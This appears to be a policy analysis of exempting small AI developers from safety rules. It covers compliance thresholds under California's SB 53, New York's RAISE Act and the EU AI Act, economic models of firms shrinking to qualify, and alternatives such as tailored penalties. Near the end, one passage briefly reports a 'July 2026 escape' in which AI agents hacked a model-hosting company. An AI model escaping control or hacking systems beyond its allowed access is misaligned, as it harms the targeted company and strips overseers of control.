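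An exempt developer's weak safeguards matter less if its models can't do what attackers need. But Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months, which suggests that this protection would be brief.

Published safety research is closest to a best-shot public good, since one good method for detecting deception can serve every developer. A small entrant could reasonably rely on other companies' research, as long as it spent enough to apply their methods.

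Exemption can also lead the exempt party to do less than it would have done without any rule. Suppose that, in the model by Laufer and colleagues, revenue is four times the final safety level, the creator and the specialist split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1, the final level is 2, and the creator earns 3. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a final safety level of at least 1.8 but exempts the creator, the creator can add nothing, leave the specialist to supply all 1.8, and earn 3.6. The regulation then lowers the final level from 2 to 1.8. In the paper's own example with three specialists, regulating only the specialists lowers safety in two of their three fields.

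### Fixed costs and firms that shrink

Governments usually exempt small firms because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a firm's size. Suppose an audit costs any developer 0.2 per period, and compliance by a full-sized developer brings the group a net gain of 1. Compliance by a developer a tenth of that size brings a gain of only 0.1, which is less than the audit costs, and the two are equal for a developer a fifth of full size.

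Kaplow shows why this reasoning is incomplete. In the model, regulation makes each unit of output less harmful but imposes a fixed cost and a per-unit cost on every firm above an output threshold. Some firms limit their output to the threshold to avoid the rules, though they would otherwise produce more.

Raising the threshold makes more firms shrink. Each saves its compliance costs but gives up profitable sales. For the firm that is only just willing to shrink, the two amounts are equal, so its decision affects society only through the change in harm. Suppose a regulated firm produces 10 units that each do 0.3 of harm, then shrinks to 6 units to become exempt. Total harm falls from 3 to 2.4 if each unregulated unit does 0.4 of harm, but rises to 4.8 if each does 0.8.

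An exemption also attracts firms that could not survive under regulation. If their output is harmful enough, the best policy is to exempt no firms, however high compliance costs are. Kaplow adds that fines, lawsuits and damage to reputation tend to be less effective against small firms. This is a standard argument for regulating small firms directly, yet governments often exempt them.

There is good evidence that firms respond to thresholds. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) finds that 40% of firms in California's carbon-trading data qualify for exemption and that emissions cluster near the limit. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) uses similar clustering below stock-market thresholds to estimate how costly firms find the rules.

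The economic damage from such clustering can be small. France applies extra labour rules to firms with at least 50 employees. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) estimates that removing these rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%, and by far less if new firms can enter easily.

AI thresholds usually depend on the computing power used to train a model. A developer that trims a training run to stay below the threshold may be able to make up the difference with better methods. The model would then be just as capable, so no reduction in harm would offset the lost oversight.

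### Concentrating on past offenders

A rating body could instead let developers earn leniency. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) offers an explanation for why many American firms seemed to obey pollution rules even though regulators rarely fined them. In Harrington's model, the regulator is lenient with firms that have good records and concentrates inspections and fines on past offenders. Complying then lets an offender avoid a fine and gives it a chance to return to the group treated leniently.

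Suppose buyers in the running example penalise a low grade only if it follows another low grade, and the largest available penalty is 1. That penalty is too small to deter under-spending even if buyers impose it after every low grade. Suppose also that a developer can only comply or under-spend by the usual amount. It under-spends while its record is good and complies after a low grade, because after one high grade the next low grade will not be penalised. It therefore complies about 36% of the time, whereas it would never comply if buyers penalised every low grade. A developer that always complies is mistakenly penalised in only 1% of periods.

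That could be an achievement for a regulator with thousands of factories and few inspectors. But a body that rates four companies can inspect them all, and a rule that leaves a dangerous developer under-spending almost two thirds of the time isn't good enough. It would be better to be lenient about paperwork. After several good audits, the body might request fewer documents from a developer while continuing to measure its spending.

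### Where the law draws the line

California's SB 53 classifies AI developers by computing power and revenue, using definitions quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and other modifications. A company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

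The law gives the smaller companies lighter duties instead of exempting them completely. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, while those that meet only the computing threshold must publish a general report on each model, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025). According to the same analysis, legislators made concessions to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the computing threshold and dropping independent audits that would have been required from 2030.

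New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that all three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The EU AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

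Computing power is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but would not count as a frontier model in California.

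Anthropic remains a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds California's threshold, and Kaplan's statement does not settle whether one does. But a company with billions in revenue would have no duties as a frontier developer under SB 53 if it kept every model just below 10²⁶ operations, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have crossed the computing threshold. Better training methods will make it more common for the law to miss such companies. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two thirds a year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

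The Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue is simple to check but has little to do with danger. Developers can plan their use of computing power in advance, but outsiders struggle to verify it. Capability is the most closely related to danger, but nobody can be sure of it before training. The measure of text prediction that Kaplan discusses also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

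Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Now the department gives advice, and only the legislature can change them. A rating body could update its definitions faster, and it could limit exemption to developers that fall below separate thresholds for revenue, computing power and tested capability.

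### Gaming, growth and the advantage of incumbents

Using several thresholds would make exemption harder to game, because a developer would have to stay small on every measure. The rating body should also count affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue, so that a company can't qualify by splitting itself up.

Exempt developers would still have a competitive advantage. In the running example, one exempt developer earns 1.5 per period while its three compliant rivals earn 0.5 each. A levy of 0.5 would take back what the exempt developer saves by under-spending, though only a government could impose one. Kaplow finds that the best tax on exempt output can be lower than the harm that output causes, because a higher tax would encourage some firms to grow back above the threshold, where their larger output would still do some harm.

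Small developers can also grow large before the rules treat them as large. Because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, a frontier developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A rating body could let each exemption expire after six months unless the developer showed that it still qualified.

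Exempting no one may protect established companies from competition. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden small developers with costs that their richer rivals could easily absorb. The article puts leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's figures suggest a smaller gap, since some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed threshold.

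The objection still holds for companies that are small and far from the frontier. Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson's *Tax Policy and the Missing Middle* (2011) finds that when taxing each firm has a fixed administrative cost, it can be best to exempt many small firms even though some larger firms shrink to qualify. If a small developer has a highly capable model, paying for its audits from a central fund is better than exempting it.

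### Alternatives to exemption

The rating body could exempt a small entrant whose risk is low today from penalties but keep measuring it, which would provide the evidence needed to end the exemption. Anthropic's published figures on its computing power already work much like this, since they carry no automatic penalty. The entrant would have little financial reason to spend more on safety, so this arrangement is suitable only while under-spending does little harm.

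Lighter duties also save a small developer money, but they don't make a developer with little to lose from a low grade easier to deter. In the running example, each percentage point of safety spending costs a developer 0.19. With the usual measurement error, an extra point of spending lowers its chance of a low grade by at most 20 percentage points, wherever the pass mark is. If a low grade would cost it less than about 0.96 in today's terms, the developer does best by spending nothing, whether the recommendation is 10% or 2%. Halving the measurement error would halve that threshold, so for developers with little to lose, more accurate measurement is more useful than a lower target.

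Tailored penalties can help if someone has influence over the developer that its customers lack. For example, a government might subsidise a consumer platform's data centres only if the platform gets a good grade. Cloud companies could refuse to host new models from a low-rated open-weight publisher, although people could still run copies elsewhere. For a business supplier with high exposure, the tailored penalty would be milder, such as moving a quarter of a contract to another supplier instead of cancelling it.

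Where no such penalty is large enough, a legislature can regulate safety spending directly. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026. The bill would set minimum spending on safety and security and limit the share of computing power that developers can use for AI research and development. Mowshowitz endorses it but would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

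A legal minimum doesn't depend on customers' willingness to act, but it still requires accurate measurement and a large enough penalty. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation of its publication and reporting duties. A fine of that size would do almost nothing to deter under-spending, because one per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for purposes other than serving paying customers cost about $40 million a quarter in 2026.

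Laws can also miss serious conduct by companies they do cover. In the July 2026 escape, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Customer pressure and domestic law may both fail to constrain a foreign state-backed company. Its own government would have to make it comply, most plausibly in return for similar restraint by other countries' developers. Each government could then use public grades to check whether the others' companies were keeping to the agreement, provided that every government gave the rating body access to its developers' records.
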